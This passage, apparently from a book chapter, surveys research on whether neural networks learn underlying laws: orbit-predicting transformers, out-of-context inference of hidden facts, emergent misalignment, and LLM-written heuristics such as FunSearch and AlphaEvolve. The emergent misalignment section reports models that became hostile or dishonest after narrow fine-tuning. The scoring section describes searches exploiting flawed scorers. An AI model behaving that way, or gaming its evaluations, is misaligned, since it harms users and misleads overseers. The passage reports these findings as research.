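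For comparison, the researchers gave a much simpler method the true positions, speeds and masses. It predicted the force in each new case from the two most similar known cases, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time. The task was therefore possible with the right information. However, recovering the formula does not prove that the predictor contained the law, because this method only looked up similar cases.

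The comparison was not entirely fair, because the simulations left out the pull between planets. An orbit therefore contained no information about the planet's mass, which the force depends on. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. The missing information is a weaker explanation for two other results. In the test on our solar system, they had rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which makes the mass irrelevant. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with masses from the same range. The movements of the two bodies in such a pair reveal both masses, but the recovered formula, m₁/exp(r), was also wrong.

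The network could predict so well without the law because an orbit is a much narrower subject than gravity. Measure a planet's coordinates x and y from the sun, and let r again be its distance. Every point on a Kepler ellipse then satisfies

r = p + ax + by

where p, a and b are fixed for each orbit. Three observed positions are enough to calculate all three numbers, and Kepler's rule for the planet's speed gives the timing. A network could continue an orbit in this way without computing a force, so lowering the loss on the next position need not lead it to Newton's law.

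Vafa and colleagues saw such a shortcut more clearly in the board game Othello. They took a network that had learned to predict moves and fine-tuned it to reproduce the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. Its original training had rewarded it for telling boards apart only when the difference affected the next move.

In a small further test, the researchers gave three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's positions at 450 times and a number for ten of those times. The numbers were forces, and the models had to fill in the rest without being told this. Most of the results were poor, even though Newton's law appears many times in such models' training text. BACON's heuristics would suit this problem. The number rises as the distance falls, so BACON would multiply the two. The product still rises as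 the distance falls, so BACON would multiply by the distance again and get a constant. The test covered only five solar systems and older models, so it is weak evidence about current models.

### Kepler-like and Newton-like transformers

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why Vafa's transformer had failed and found that a few general design choices made a large difference.

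One problem was that the coordinates were divided into bins. As with the numbers in the grokking experiments, nothing in the input showed the order of the bins, and Vafa's network had only partly learned it. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the coordinates from the network's internal numbers, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this inaccurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on the distance between two bodies. Using fewer bins helped a lot in a simpler test task, but it makes the positions coarser.

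The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which Vafa's team had tried and found worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors that build up when the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. They added random noise to the earlier positions during training so the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

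The network still didn't arrive at Newton's law until the researchers limited how many earlier positions it could use. They searched for the force and for the dimensions of the ellipse with linear probes, and compared a network that used 100 earlier positions with one that used only two:

| | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

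A short calculation shows why having only two positions favours a method based on the force. A planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance causes an acceleration of 1, and its position is recorded every 0.2 units of time. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it carried on in a straight line at the same speed, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull moves this point towards the sun by the acceleration times the square of the time step, or 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. Two positions are too few to calculate the ellipse from the formula above, but they are enough for this method, provided the network can work out the pull at each distance.

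These results weaken any claim that transformers cannot learn something like Newton's law from orbits. They also show how much depends on the designer. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's mechanics needs only the current position and the previous one, though this is a much weaker hint than the laws that Lemos and colleagues built in.

The task was also easier than Vafa's in that the sun had the same mass in every simulation, whereas the mass of Vafa's suns varied tenfold. If the sun's mass were unknown, two positions would not be enough, because a planet in the same place at the same speed will follow different paths around a light sun and a heavy one. As in the chess studies, the probes do not show that the network uses the information they find, whereas Vafa's tests examined whether a network could use what it had learned for a new task. Liu and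 colleagues also acknowledge that their network does not output an equation. Someone would still have to extract one, for instance by symbolic regression.

The network that used 100 positions and represented orbits as ellipses made more accurate predictions than the network that represented forces. A network can average out small errors over many earlier positions, but not when it calculates from only the last two. Anyone who chose between these networks by predictive accuracy alone would therefore pick Kepler's solution over Newton's.

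## Inferring an unstated fact from scattered training examples

Vafa and colleagues needed indirect tests to show that their transformer predicted orbits accurately without learning the force that shapes them. Researchers can test a language model more directly, by training it on examples that each reveal very little and then asking it about the fact that would explain all of them.

### An unnamed city

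Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on geographical statements about places with code names. Two of the examples amounted to this:

- City 50337 is 11,800 kilometres from Santiago.
- City 50337 is north of Kinshasa.

City 50337 was Paris, and four other codes stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one. The researchers also changed each distance by a random amount of up to 200 km and rounded the result, so that the model could not match it to a memorised figure.

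No single example can identify the place. Paris is about 3,200 km from Cairo, but so are Brussels and Copenhagen, and Kampala also fits if the distances are inexact. A second distance, about 4,200 km from Dakar, rules out Copenhagen and Kampala, which are both over 1,000 km further away. Brussels is only about 260 km further from Dakar than Paris is, so separating those two reliably takes more examples. The model received 5,045 examples for each place.

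After training, the researchers asked which city each code stood for, in a new conversation that contained no distances. The model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use the answer to respond to other questions. When asked to pick a common food in the city from five dishes, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%, even though the other four came from nearby countries. Its fine-tuning examples had contained no questions about names or food.

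A model that answers "Paris" to every such question would sometimes be right by luck. Treutlein and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model named each city when asked about the codes in general. For multiple-choice questions, they compared its answers with those of the model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model consistently did better than both baselines.

The model was told in every prompt that a company used ID numbers for real cities, so it didn't have to come up with the idea that "50337" was a place, much as BACON didn't have to choose its two columns of numbers. The researchers had also deliberately picked famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even if the examples included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The 56% success rate therefore applies to favourable cases.

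### Coins and functions

Treutlein and colleagues tried four other kinds of hidden fact, with GPT-3.5 results as follows:

| Task | One training example | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How often it lands heads | Usually the right direction of bias, poor on the exact number |
| Functions | An input of 19 gives 6 | Divide by 3 and round down | Correct definitions for most of the simple functions |
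| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd | The value of each | 80% average probability for the right value |

The coin experiment shows most clearly that the models combined many examples. Even an ideal statistician needs at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% accuracy, whether a coin has a 70% or an 80% chance of heads. When asked to choose between the two numbers, all the models preferred 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly. The researchers used the strength of this preference to correctly identify the training coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The weights therefore contained information from many flips, although the models could not state it reliably.

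The model's success varied by function. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but never showed any sign of identifying x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. It had apparently learned that the function adds a small number, but not which one. Yet in a separate experiment it could define x + 883. Treutlein and colleagues had no firm explanation for this. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both models, which did not include the functions task.

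### During training or when someone asks

The model might have stored the distances separately and worked out the city only when asked. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model without the fine-tuning and had it answer without writing out any steps. It essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. A model that can't infer the answer from examples in its prompt is unlikely to infer it from examples it recalls, so the researchers concluded that the inference probably happens during fine-tuning.

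This evidence is reasonable but indirect. Fine-tuning used far more than 200 examples, though increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little difference. Weights may also store distances in a form that is easier to use than text.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of a fine-tuned model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. In one task, they trained it to choose the safer of two options without telling it which was safer, and it could then describe itself as cautious. When they restricted the training to one layer, the effect was close to adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state. This vector favoured words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Training a steering vector directly, without changing the rest of the model, also worked.

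Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a representation of caution, which it used for many purposes, and that training shifted the model towards it. This shift would explain why the model made better choices on the training examples and also described itself differently. If so, the inference takes place during training but need not involve any chain of reasoning, because gradient descent only has to adjust some numbers until they activate a concept the model already has.

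This explanation is less certain for cities and functions. Their steering vectors did not favour any recognisable words and varied greatly between training runs. They were also not very similar to the difference between the model's representations of the code and of the real name. Fine-tuning all the layers produced almost no correct answers on these two tasks. Fine-tuning one well-chosen layer worked better, probably because it reduced overfitting. Whether a model infers the hidden fact can therefore depend on which layers are fine-tuned, even when the training examples are the same.

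### Pangolin, Albatross and Axolotl

In the city experiment, training supplied the observations and the model had to find the fact behind them. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, used training to supply the possible explanations instead. They used three fictitious chatbots, the first two borrowed from earlier work by Berglund and colleagues (2023):

- Pangolin always answers in German.
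- Albatross answers only "yes" or "no", and always wrongly.
- Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on questions and answers that described these habits but contained no examples of them. They then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one of the habits, and asked what it was called and how it behaved. To answer "Pangolin", the model had to connect its German replies with a description it had seen only in training.

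Imran and colleagues call this abduction because it has the following form:

1. If the chatbot is Pangolin, it answers in German.
2. The answers are in German.
3. So the chatbot is probably Pangolin.

This is close to Peirce's pattern. Imran and colleagues class the city experiment as induction because the model has to find what many observations have in common.

GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, and named each of the other chatbots less than 1% of the time. But it already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies, so the German raised the odds of that answer roughly fivefold. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and even named Axolotl less often after seeing replies full of words beginning with vowels. It was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot. GPT-4o mini failed the naming test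 for all three.

One success in six attempts, with a name the model already favoured, is modest evidence. It also doesn't show how the model reached the answer. The model may have inferred the habit from the replies and then recalled which chatbot has it, or training may have linked "German" and "Pangolin" so closely that German text made the name more likely. Imran and colleagues point out that only the first method would let the model answer questions such as which chatbot would *not* have written these replies.

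In a second experiment, the examples of the behaviour also came from training. Over seven rounds, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on replies in which a growing share of words began with vowels. A version that had first learned the chatbot descriptions reached 50% after four rounds, while one without them needed all seven. The first version also called itself Axolotl more often than before in rounds one to five, but less often from round six on. The descriptions evidently made the habit easier to learn. The decline may mean that the model had forgotten the descriptions by then, or that recognising Axolotl was not what had helped.

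### Insecure code and old bird names

Researchers hid a fact on purpose in these experiments, but Jan Betley and colleagues came across a related effect by accident in 2025, which they called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that they fine-tuned a model to write code with security flaws, and that it then gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about subjects such as power and society. The model still refused direct requests for harmful help, so the training had not simply removed its safeguards. Other researchers have since found the effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of models, and after fine-tuning on other narrow kinds of bad advice.

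A second finding by Betley and colleagues, from late 2025, was unrelated to harm. Training on outdated bird names made a model answer as though it were living in the nineteenth century, according to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026).

Such weak clues could add up quickly. Suppose that an old bird name is ten times as likely in a nineteenth-century text as in a modern one, and that the odds of a text being from the nineteenth century start at 1 to 1,000. If the names count as independent clues, three of them bring the odds to even, and six bring them to 1,000 to 1. But the examples fit equally well with a modern writer who happens to use old names for birds, and no number of bird names can decide between the two hypotheses. If a model trained on these examples starts discussing the telegraph as a recent invention, something other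 than the examples must have favoured the nineteenth-century hypothesis.

### The kind of author who would write this

One explanation is that a language model learns to represent what kind of person is writing during pretraining, its initial training on a huge collection of text, because this helps it predict text by many different people. Fine-tuning on insecure code then makes the model behave more like the kind of person who would write such code, including in the opinions it expresses about power and society. In the same way, fine-tuning on old bird names makes it behave more like a nineteenth-century author.

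A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). A course provides an innocent reason to write insecure code, or in Harman's terms a rival explanation, so the code no longer suggests a malicious author.

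*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also looked for this character inside one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It found a small set of directions in the model's internal numbers that existed before fine-tuning and were common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training data. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the share to as much as 45.4%. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening individual ones. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

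These interventions show that such a character exists in the models and can cause the bad answers. They are weaker evidence about why training strengthens that character, because suppressing a general tendency to be malicious would reduce malicious answers whatever their cause.

Models can sometimes report the change themselves. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that called its new habit "adding a dash of danger to my replies". No single training example would have revealed that this habit extended to other subjects. This resembles the naming of City 50337, except that the model describes its own behaviour.

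### Explanations without a character

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of such broad effects as contested, and other explanations do not involve an imagined author. One, which *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) attributes to Soligo and colleagues, is that training produces general misalignment more readily than misalignment confined to one task. In the addition networks, the general rule replaced memorised answers because it needed smaller weights. Similarly, "be harmful" may take a smaller adjustment than "be harmful only when writing code".

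*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* examines whether the original model already represents the training examples and the test questions in similar ways, in which case a change to one would naturally affect the other. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some support for this. Misalignment varied considerably between questions, and they could predict some of this variation from the model's internal response to each question before fine-tuning. The two accounts are compatible, because a shared character may be part of why the model represents such different texts similarly.

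Some of the effect may also come from details of the data or the measurement. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately. Most of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the replies in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that the measured rate can change substantially when a different language model judges the same answers, or when researchers move the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. Such problems make individual percentages unreliable, but they do not easily explain why describing the code as course material should make so much difference.

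A good explanation should also predict what a new set of training data will do. Ye and colleagues collected 6,575 datasets with unexpected side effects and tested people on 64 datasets of varying difficulty. Machine-learning researchers identified the side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A recent language model identified it in 86%, so the data contain clues that people miss. Such effects also occur in ordinary development. Ye and colleagues report that data meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, more dishonest.

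### The same examples in different models

A model whose pretraining data never mentioned Paris could not name it, however many distances it received. The Istanbul error shows a subtler dependence on pretraining, since GPT-3.5's data must have included Ankara, but the model still gave the more famous city. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, studied this dependence with OLMo3 and Apertus, whose developers have published copies saved at many points during pretraining. They fine-tuned successive copies of OLMo3 on hidden cities, hidden functions and insecure code.

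More pretraining did not steadily improve the results. The ability to identify cities and functions appeared and disappeared from one saved copy to another. The same insecure code examples made some copies more misaligned and others slightly safer. Scores on common tests remained stable over the same period, so these swings do not reflect changes in general ability.

Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern without fine-tuning. They put about a hundred ordinary facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his dog's name, into the prompt without identifying him. From a certain point in pretraining, the larger OLMo3 model named him about 90% of the time. When a question required a further step, such as naming his doctor, accuracy varied between 20% and 95% across neighbouring checkpoints. A model could therefore identify him but fail to use what it had learned about him elsewhere.

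Wen and colleagues suspect that general and superficial ways of processing text compete for limited space in the network, and that the most recent pretraining data affect which prevails. Larger models generalised more often but still failed suddenly on harder tasks.

Earlier fine-tuning can also affect how far a newly trained behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained models under particular opening instructions and found that the new behaviour spread further to other situations if previous training had made the character the model adopted under those instructions more like its usual one.

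## Language models that write heuristics as program code

The model that learned to identify "City 50337" stored the answer in its weights, where nobody could read it. Language models can also write rules as program code, which people can read and computers can test. Several systems since 2023 combine the two sources of machine intelligence in this way. A language model proposes heuristics as code, and an ordinary program runs them and keeps the best.

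### FunSearch's loop

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, is the best-documented example. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes the system, which they designed for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to score. One such problem is online bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each has to go into a bin before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible.

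A person first writes three pieces of code: a program that scores a heuristic by counting the bins it uses on sample lists of items, a first version of the heuristic, and a skeleton that puts each item into the bin to which the heuristic gives the highest priority. FunSearch then repeats these steps:

1. It picks two earlier heuristics from its database, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts them into a prompt as version 0 and version 1, with the better one second, and adds the empty heading of a version 2.
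3. The language model writes version 2.
4. The scoring program runs the new heuristic on the sample lists. FunSearch discards it if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid packing.
5. If it passes, FunSearch stores it in the database with its score.

FunSearch divides the database into separate groups called islands to keep the search from getting stuck on variations of one mediocre idea. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island. The published results took about a million proposals. The language model, Codey, was trained on a large body of code, and its weights did not change during the search.

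EURISKO's loop was similar, but its simple changes to code worked well only on very short pieces. For later programs that evolved heuristics, people had to define the permitted changes by hand for each kind of task. A language model learns from examples of how programmers write and revise code, so more of its changes make sense.

### A packing rule beside best fit

FunSearch started from a hand-written rule called best fit, which puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. One of the heuristics it found is only a few lines long. Let s be the size of the item, b the free space in a bin, and g = b − s the gap that would remain. The priorities are:

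- for the bin that best fit would choose: s × (1,000 − b × g) − g⁴
- for every other bin: 1,000 − b × g

Suppose every bin has a capacity of 150. Bin A has 60 left, bin B has 90 left, and an item of size 40 arrives.

| Bin | Free space | Gap | Priority under FunSearch's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 40 × (1,000 − 1,200) − 160,000 = −168,000 |
| B | 90 | 50 | 1,000 − 4,500 = −3,500 |
| Empty bin | 150 | 110 | 1,000 − 16,500 = −15,500 |

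Best fit puts the item into A and leaves a gap of 20, while FunSearch's rule puts it into B and leaves a gap of 50. If the next two items have sizes 60 and 50, best fit puts the first into B, where 30 remains, so the second needs a third bin. Under FunSearch's rule, the two items exactly fill A and B respectively.

Best fit would have done better if the next item had been a 90, because B would still have had room for it. FunSearch's rule uses the fullest bin only when the item fits tightly, because small gaps may stay empty. Whether this works better than best fit depends on which sizes are common.

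Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared the number of bins each rule used with a lower bound on the number needed even when all the items are known in advance. The table gives each rule's excess over that bound. The OR lists come from a public collection, and the Weibull lists have item sizes drawn from a distribution similar to those in many real scheduling problems. FunSearch evolved a separate heuristic for each of the two kinds of list.

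| Test lists | First fit (first bin with room) | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1, the shortest OR lists | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4, the longest OR lists | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

For every 10,000 bins needed at minimum, best fit uses 379 extra bins on the longest Weibull lists and FunSearch's heuristic uses 3. The heuristic for the OR lists was trained only on lists as short as those in OR1, but it generalised to longer ones. These gains are large, but they are measured against two simple rules. Some earlier evolved heuristics had matched best fit, and some that kept a record of past items had beaten it.

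Unlike best fit, the rule above can fail when the units change. If someone measures the same items in units a hundred times larger, so that bins hold 1.5 and the items have sizes 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the number 1,000 outweighs everything else in the formula. The 0.4 still goes into B, but the 0.6 now goes into an empty bin although it would fill A exactly. All the training lists used one scale, so the score did not penalise a rule that depends on it. Someone who reads the code can spot this and rescale the sizes, which would be much harder with a trained network.

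### What the code revealed about cap sets

FunSearch's best-known mathematical result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in which no three lie on a line. Each point has n coordinates, all of them 0, 1 or 2, and lines may wrap around from 2 to 0. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to n = 6. For n = 8, the largest known cap set had 496 points, and FunSearch wrote a program that builds one with 512, though only 4 of 140 runs succeeded. Since this beat every published result, the language model cannot simply have reproduced it from its training data.

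Readable code helped more directly with the related problem of finding a lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with n. FunSearch raised that bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program and noticed that it treated the coordinates in four symmetrical groups of three, which a list of points would probably not have shown them. They restricted the search to solutions with this symmetry, which made larger cases manageable, and the bound rose to 2.2202. The best known upper bound is 2.756, so the true value is still far from settled.

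### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a more powerful successor to FunSearch. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a file. It also needed thousands of proposals instead of millions. Its prompts can include scientific papers and the results of earlier attempts, and it can spend hours testing one proposal. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, supplied most of the ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.

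Google used AlphaEvolve to improve Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. The problem resembles bin packing with machines as bins, except that a job needs both processors and memory. A machine that runs out of memory may have idle processors that no job can use. According to Google DeepMind (2025), a simple heuristic from AlphaEvolve had run in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The company also valued the heuristic because engineers could read the code, debug it and predict what it would do.

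This is the company's own figure. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called the gains impressive in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025), but noted that Google had published too little for him to evaluate them in depth.

### AlphaEvolve's mathematical results

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved a search heuristic instead of a solution. Each heuristic received the best solution so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early heuristics were good at making large improvements from a poor start, and later ones at making small adjustments.

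The AlphaEvolve result that attracted the most attention is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they could not be applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices, which is where the savings add up.

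Davis doubted that this mattered much. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers, so the new method needs between 50 and 144 multiplications for matrices of real numbers. Applied repeatedly to large n-by-n matrices, the method takes time proportional to about n^2.79, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's. Theoretical methods too cumbersome for practical use have already reached about n^2.37.

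He had similar doubts about another highlighted result, an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions. The previous record was 592, and the best known upper bound is 868. Davis also criticised the team for listing only the problems on which AlphaEvolve had set a record, and for not reporting how much human effort and computing time each took. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell how well the system would do on a new problem.

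The correctness of the mathematical results is easier to settle than their importance. Novikov and colleagues published the constructions, so anyone can multiply out the 48 products or measure the distances between the spheres without trusting Google or its models. Nobody outside the company can check the 0.7% figure this way.

### Open versions and commercial uses

AlphaEvolve was not available outside Google at first, so others built their own versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to further problems, lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open system and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Under equal conditions, the system also did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems. These results suggest that the method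 does not depend on anything only Google has.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported uses in science, electricity grids and business. Digital Today's *Google DeepMind releases one year results for AlphaEvolve* lists claims including 30% fewer errors in detecting DNA variants, doubled training speed for large models at the payment company Klarna, and delivery routes more than 15,000 km a year shorter at FM Logistic. These claims also come from the companies. The FM Logistic figure is impossible to judge without knowing the total distance its vehicles drive.

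### Planning heuristics in Python

A fairer test compares model-written heuristics with specialists' best, on problems that outsiders can run. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports such a test for planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A planner searches through possible situations, and a heuristic estimates how many actions each one is from the goal.

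Researchers have worked on general planning heuristics since the early 1970s. The FF heuristic, one of the most widely used, solves a simplified version of the problem in which actions never undo anything, and counts the actions in that solution. It works for any planning problem, whereas a heuristic for one type of problem, or domain, can use knowledge specific to that domain. People used to have to write such heuristics by hand or train a program on each domain.

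Corrêa and colleagues gave a language model a description of a domain, two sample tasks, heuristics for two other domains and a list of common mistakes. They asked for a heuristic 25 times, tried all 25 on training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. Unlike FunSearch, their method never showed the model its earlier attempts. They tested it on eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, each with 90 test tasks, most of them much larger than the training tasks. In Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks, the largest training task had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488.

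The Blocksworld heuristic that DeepSeek R1 wrote adds 1 for every block in the wrong place, plus 2 for each block on top of it. If a stack has A at the bottom, B in the middle and C on top, and both A and B are in the wrong place, A contributes 5 and B contributes 3, for a total of 8. The rule counts C twice, so it can overestimate the number of actions. A rough estimate can still guide a search well, and this one takes little time to compute.

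The table shows how many test tasks each method solved. The additive heuristic was the best of the six general heuristics in Fast Downward, a highly optimised planner written in C++. The learned heuristic ran in the same planner and used statistical training on each domain. DeepSeek R1's heuristics ran in Pyperplan, a slow planner written in Python for teaching.

| Domain (90 tasks each) | FF, Pyperplan | Additive, Fast Downward | Learned, Fast Downward | DeepSeek R1, Pyperplan |
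|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 44 | 72 | 66 |
| Childsnack | 17 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Floortile | 10 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 28 | 33 | 37 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 33 | 38 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 73 | 70 |
| Transport | 29 | 51 | 28 | 59 |
| Total (720) | 243 | 324 | 371 | 373 |

DeepSeek R1's heuristics solved the most tasks in total, despite the slower planner. But their lead over the additive heuristic comes from three domains, especially Spanner, and they did worse in four others. In Spanner, an agent walks down a one-way corridor, collecting spanners, and needs a fresh one to tighten each nut at the end. If it leaves too many spanners behind, it can never finish. The six general heuristics each solved 30 Spanner tasks. DeepSeek R1's heuristic assigns a spanner to each nut and adds a large number to its estimate if none is left, which steers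 the search away from these dead ends.

The general heuristics work without any knowledge of this kind, so the learned heuristic is a closer comparison for the model-written ones. The two kinds perform almost equally well, but the model-written heuristics have the advantage of being readable. All the experiments together cost about $7.

Language models often make mistakes when they write plans directly. When a model writes a heuristic instead, the planner checks every step, so a bad heuristic can slow the search or make it run out of time but cannot produce an invalid plan.

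### Programs and direct answers on ARC puzzles

In bin packing and planning, people already knew they wanted a heuristic and how to measure it. The puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, pose a different problem. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, then apply the same change to a new grid.

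A network can write a program that explains the examples and then run it on the new input grid, or it can predict the output grid directly. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the first method, which they call induction, with the second, which they call transduction. They trained one network for each method, starting both from Llama 3.1 8B and using the same puzzles. People had written Python solutions to between 100 and 160 puzzles, and other language models had recombined these solutions into as many as 400,000 new puzzles.

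The program writer produced up to 20,000 programs for each puzzle. Li and colleagues ran them on the examples, discarded those that gave a wrong grid, and let the rest vote on the answer. The direct network had no programs to test. Instead, it trained briefly on each puzzle's own examples before it answered, and compared its answers across several altered versions of the puzzle. On 400 validation puzzles, with two attempts each, the results were:

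| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Writing a program | 38% |
| Answering directly | 43% |
| Both | 56.75% |
| Average person | 60.2% |
| Best person | 97.8% |

The combined system used the direct answer only when no program fitted the examples. It did much better than either method alone because the two solved different puzzles. New networks with different random starting weights showed the same division, so it was not an accident of training. Programs did better at counting and at puzzles that combine several ideas, while direct answers did better at judgements that are easy to make by eye but awkward to define in code, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

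A program can fit all the examples and still be wrong. Suppose the largest shape turns blue in every example and is also the leftmost. "Colour the largest shape" and "colour the leftmost shape" both fit the examples, but they may give different answers for the new grid. About 9% of the programs that fitted all the examples were wrong in this way. In roughly half of the affected puzzles, most of the fitting programs were still right, so a vote among them gave the correct answer.

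Program writing also needs many attempts. With only 384 programs per puzzle, the program writer solved 14% of the puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's public competition, neither method alone scored much above 40%, and all the top entries combined the two. Language models have since come close to solving all of these original puzzles, so the 2024 results are now mainly useful for comparing the two methods.

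### Dependence on the score

All these systems need a program that can test proposals quickly and automatically. Romera-Paredes and colleagues add that the score should reflect small improvements. They therefore considered proofs of theorems unsuitable for FunSearch, because a nearly correct proof gets no credit. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments. The blinded test of MYCIN would not meet the need for fast, automatic testing, because it relied on eight specialists, who could not have judged a million versions of its rules.

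The search also finds programs that score well only because of a mistake in the scoring. If the scoring program for cap sets counted points without checking for lines, a program that returned all 6,561 points in eight dimensions would beat every real cap set. EURISKO's H59 exploited such a gap by claiming credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Novikov and colleagues guarded against a subtler error in their work on matrices. A method with very slightly wrong numbers can look correct on a computer, so they rounded every number to the nearest integer or half-integer before testing the result.

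Defining the score can take longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often discovered what they should have asked for only after seeing the first results. This is a new form of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, in which the expert has to state exactly what counts as a solution instead of the rules for finding one.

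### The origin of the proposals

Anyone can read the finished heuristic, but the process that proposed it, which in Peirce's terms is the formation of a hypothesis, is hidden in the model's weights. The packing rule contains a fourth power, for example, and the code does not show why Codey tried one. The program tests the hypothesis in the open, but the test shows only that the rule worked on the sample lists.

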